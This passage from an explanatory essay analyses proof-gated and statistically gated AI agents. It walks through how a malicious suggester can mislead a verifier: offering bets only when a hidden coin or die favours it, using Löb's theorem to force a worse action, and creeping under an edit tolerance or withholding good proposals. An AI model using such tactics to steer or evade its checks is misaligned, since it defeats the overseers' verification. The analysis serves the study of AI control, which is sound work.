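This table shows the original garden example rerun with four proof budgets. As before, the default is to do nothing, and the suggester offers the best action it can prove. The loss is how much worse the agent's action is than replanting.

| Proof budget | Actions that pass | What the agent does | Expected utility | Loss | Garden altered |
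|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 lines | Watering | Waters | 0.55 | 0.35 | 5% |
| 1,000 lines | Watering, paving | Paves | 0.60 | 0.30 | 95% |
| 10,000 lines | Watering, paving, ladybirds | Releases ladybirds | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1% |
| 50,000 lines | All four | Replants | 0.90 | 0 | 40% |

Expected utility rises at every step, while the share of the garden that the agent alters goes up, down and up again. Owners who had watched the agent water the beds for years might conclude that it was cautious by nature, and then be surprised when a modest upgrade to the suggester led it to pave the garden. A safety record with a weak suggester is therefore poor evidence of how the same agent will behave with a stronger one.

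The bias toward predictable actions also disappears by 50,000 lines. If watering and paving count as the predictable actions, they make up all the provable actions at 250 and 1,000 lines, two-thirds at 10,000, and half at 50,000, which is also their share of all acceptable actions.

An agent that is cautious because it can't find proofs becomes less cautious as proof search improves, and it loses less performance to the proof requirement. By late 2026, AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs that settled famous open problems in mathematics, so designers shouldn't count on proofs staying hard to find.

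Some caution remains even when the search improves. In the pessimistic model of the unstudied beetle, no proof of any length shows that releasing it is at least as good as doing nothing. Only learning more about the beetle would help. A theorem that limits how much the agent may alter also applies equally to weak and strong proposers.

The owners could instead set the verifier to reject any proof over 250 lines. The agent would go on watering, but only because watering happens to have the shortest proof. If the limit were 1,000 lines, the agent would pave the garden.

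A stronger search can also make the real result worse if the model contains a mistake. Suppose the agent's axioms wrongly treat a fertiliser as harmless at any dose, and the garden's owners don't know about the error. In the model, a heavy dose has a utility of 0.80, and proving this takes 20,000 lines. In reality, that dose kills most of the plants and has a utility of 0.10. With a budget of 10,000 lines, the agent can't complete the proof, so it releases the ladybirds, which have a provable utility of 0.70. With 30,000 lines, it completes the proof and spreads the fertiliser.

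### A suggester with its own ends

The results in the table also depend on the suggester offering the best action it can prove. A suggester that prefers paving could be able to find proofs of 50,000 lines and still offer only paving. The agent would then do 0.30 worse than if it replanted, but still better than its default.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft on tiling agents describes a worse possibility. An agent accepts any action with an expected value above $20. One action pays $50 if a fair coin shows heads and $10 if it shows tails, so its expected value is ½ × $50 + ½ × $10 = $30. (The draft mistakenly gives $25, which is also above the threshold.) The suggester can see the coin and offers the action only when it shows tails. The agent therefore gets $10 each time it accepts, even though the calculations it checks are all correct.

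The agent's mistake is to ignore what the offer tells it about the coin. If the suggester makes the offer with probability h when the coin shows heads and t when it shows tails, the expected payment, given that the agent has received an offer, is

(50h + 10t) ÷ (h + t)

This is $30 if the suggester offers the action equally often in both cases, and $10 if it offers it only on tails. The action is worth at least $20 as long as h is at least a third of t, so the agent can tolerate limited bias in the suggester.

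A logical proof about the payment itself doesn't have this weakness. The suggester can't prove that the action pays at least $20, because it pays $10 on tails. If the payments were $50 and $25, it could prove this, and the conclusion would hold no matter when it chose to make the offer. Learning a further fact can change a probability, but it can't invalidate a proof whose premises are true. A proof about expected utility also remains valid, but it has this weakness because the average it describes may no longer be relevant once the agent knows which cases the suggester selected.

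The assurance that an agent does no worse than its default, even if the suggester is untrusted, can fail if the suggester knows something that the agent's expected-utility calculation leaves out. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the suggester receives only the agent's observation, o, which EU(o, a) already takes into account, so its suggestion carries no further information about the world. A more capable suggester is likely to know more that the calculation leaves out.

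In the garden example, the danger is greatest with the neighbour's bet, in which the garden is bulldozed if the die lands on one particular face. A suggester that has already seen the die and wants the garden destroyed can offer the bet only when that face comes up. The proof is still valid, but the agent loses the garden every time it accepts.

The agent could try to calculate the expected utility of an action given that the suggester offered it. But it would need a reliable model of the suggester, and the design was supposed to let people distrust the suggester. It could demand a proof that covers every face of the die, which would block this bet but also many worthwhile risks. It could also keep a record of results. If the offers didn't depend on the coin, ten $10 payments in a row would have a probability of only 1 in 1,024, so the agent would soon have reason to be suspicious. A record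 would help little with the neighbour's bet, because the first loss destroys the garden.

### A proof that makes itself true

Plain logical proof has a different weakness when the theorem is about the agent's own choice. The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) considers an agent that chooses by proving what would follow from each action, which is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT). In the example, a malicious proof searcher uses a valid proof to make the agent take the worse of two actions.

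The agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and 10 if it takes action 2. It takes action a if it receives a valid proof of a statement of the form "If I take a, I get u, and if I don't take a, I get at most u." The malicious searcher looks only for a proof of statement X: "If the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it doesn't take action 1, it gets at most 5."

X looks false, since action 2 pays 10. But the argument runs as follows.

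1. Suppose X has a proof. The searcher will find it and give it to the agent.
2. The agent will check the proof, find that it is valid, and take action 1.
3. X will then be true. The agent gets 5, and the second half of X holds because, in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false.
4. The proof system can work all this out by examining the programs, so it can prove that if X is provable, X is true.
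5. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable.

The searcher finds the proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have taken 10. The verifier works correctly, and the proof system proves nothing false.

In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that an ordinary searcher would accept any suitable proof, including the natural proof that action 2 is best. The malicious searcher succeeds by ignoring the natural proofs. It also goes through all possible proofs in order, which takes exponential time, so this attack would be easier for a powerful suggester than for a weak one.

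The same thing could happen without malice. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before rewarding action 2. The natural proof that action 2 is best must then cover that calculation, which makes it longer, but the self-fulfilling proof for action 1 doesn't need to. A searcher that starts with actions likely to have short proofs might find the self-fulfilling proof first. Its preference for short proofs would then lead the agent to the worse action, with a proof that appears to rule out the better one.

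*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses the standard repair, which Nesov proposed and which is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent considers the utility of any action, it looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If the proof system is sound, the agent will never find such a proof, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false. The repair blocks arguments that make a claim about an action true by first proving that the agent won't take it.

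Benson-Tilsen studies a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, and proves that the only search strategy guaranteeing them the best action is playing chicken, or a search order with the same effect. But an agent that plays chicken deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

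It would also be awkward to add to a proof-gated agent. Something has to search for proofs that the agent won't take an action. A malicious suggester would have no reason to report these proofs, and a small verifier that only checks the proofs it receives can't search for them.

A reader of the post suggested that the agent could instead treat its own output as a black box, so that it couldn't prove in advance what it would do. cousin_it replied that the agent seems to need its own source code to recognise that a proof is about its action. The reader also suggested adding a little randomness to the agent's choices. cousin_it objected that this causes problems when the world contains several copies of the agent. If the copies share one source of randomness, the designers have in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each copy has its own source, the randomness doesn't help the agent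 work out what the others will do.

Fallenstein and Soares's target theorem avoids this trap when an action's expected utility doesn't depend on what the agent will choose. The theorem compares the values of actions 1 and 2 directly. Since 5 is less than 10, a sound theory can't prove that action 1 is at least as good. Benson-Tilsen notes that evaluating each possible policy separately would also give correct answers, but studies the riskier form because it can represent agents that recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

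### Certificates that allow for error

Later Gödel machines replaced proofs with tests, and some researchers have since tried to recover part of the lost guarantee with statistics. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate that accepts a change to a system only if fresh tests give strong enough evidence that it is an improvement. The designers choose a limit, δ, on the probability that the gate will *ever* accept a change that isn't an improvement. One way to divide this error budget is to give the kth test an error rate of

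δ ÷ [k(k + 1)]

These error rates add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. If δ is 5%, the first test can be wrong at most 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%.

As a proposer submits more changes, a statistical gate has to require more evidence for each new one. If it tested a million useless changes at the same error rate, some would pass by luck. A verifier, by contrast, can check a million formal proofs without weakening any of them. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, a small but real improvement would pass a test with a 5% error rate 28.7% of the time, but only 4.6% of the time at the error rate for the tenth test.

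Wu and colleagues tried the gate on a program that adjusts its own settings for numerical integration, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted any change that looked good in a quick trial, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the gate, none did. The final success rate rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and the gate needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that used a 5% error rate for every test did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. On a stricter version of the task, the program adopted no bad changes even with the quick trial alone, so the gate only added evaluations.

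In a test with an image classifier, the gate accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It then rejected one that had looked 0.4 points better during development. In a later audit, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better, so the agent lost very little by keeping the old one. But the guarantee covers average performance on a chosen measure, so a change could raise the average and still introduce a rare disaster.

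Gates can also reject many changes that are worth making. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied changes to a *harness*, the prompts, code and tools around a language model. The gate accepted only two of 288 proposed changes to a coding agent. In a separate audit, between 26% and 39% of the proposals appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. Those estimates are uncertain, but further runs confirmed that at least one rejected change was an improvement. Its estimated benefit was almost three times the required amount, but the gate had too little data to rule out a benefit below that amount. A shortage of test data can therefore restrict an agent much as a small proof budget does.

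*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a system that lets a language-model agent edit its own harness. A gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain. It lowers this estimate further if the edit changes the pattern of results, and accepts the edit if the final figure is no lower than a small negative tolerance. Otherwise it keeps the old version, and it may do so indefinitely.

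The tolerance lets an edit pass even if it makes the agent slightly worse. If each of a hundred edits lowered the agent's score by 0.005, the score would fall by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues, whose own gate requires strict improvement, cite earlier research on medical software that calls this gradual decline *bio-creep*. A proposer with its own goals might deliberately choose edits that fall within the tolerance. Sengupta acknowledges that the proposer may exploit weaknesses in the statistics, and does not prove that the system would remain safe if it did.

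In a test on 52 software tasks, SEA's gate for harness edits accepted nothing. The agent still solved 36 tasks, while a control with the same settings and no gate solved 29. Sengupta attributes the difference to luck, since the gate had left the agent unchanged. The full system ran with this gate switched off, because one round of the gate's tests took about 90 minutes. It solved 34 tasks, five more than the control, but that is weak evidence from a single run when luck alone can produce a gain of seven.

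Sengupta also argues that a gate can only select among behaviours that the underlying model already produces. Ten of the 52 tasks were not solved by any version of the agent, and a stricter or looser gate wouldn't have changed that. Using a stronger model made a larger difference. Without any of SEA's mechanisms, the weakest model solved 18 tasks and the strongest solved 28.

Cai and colleagues express the same limit mathematically. If each proposal independently has a probability P of meeting the target, the chance that the agent adopts a qualifying change from N proposals is at most 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. With P at 1%, this maximum is less than 10% for ten proposals and about 95% for 300. A stronger proposer can increase it by making better proposals, which raises P, or more of them, which raises N. But if the proposer deliberately withholds every qualifying change, P is zero and the agent can't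 adopt one, whichever gate it uses.
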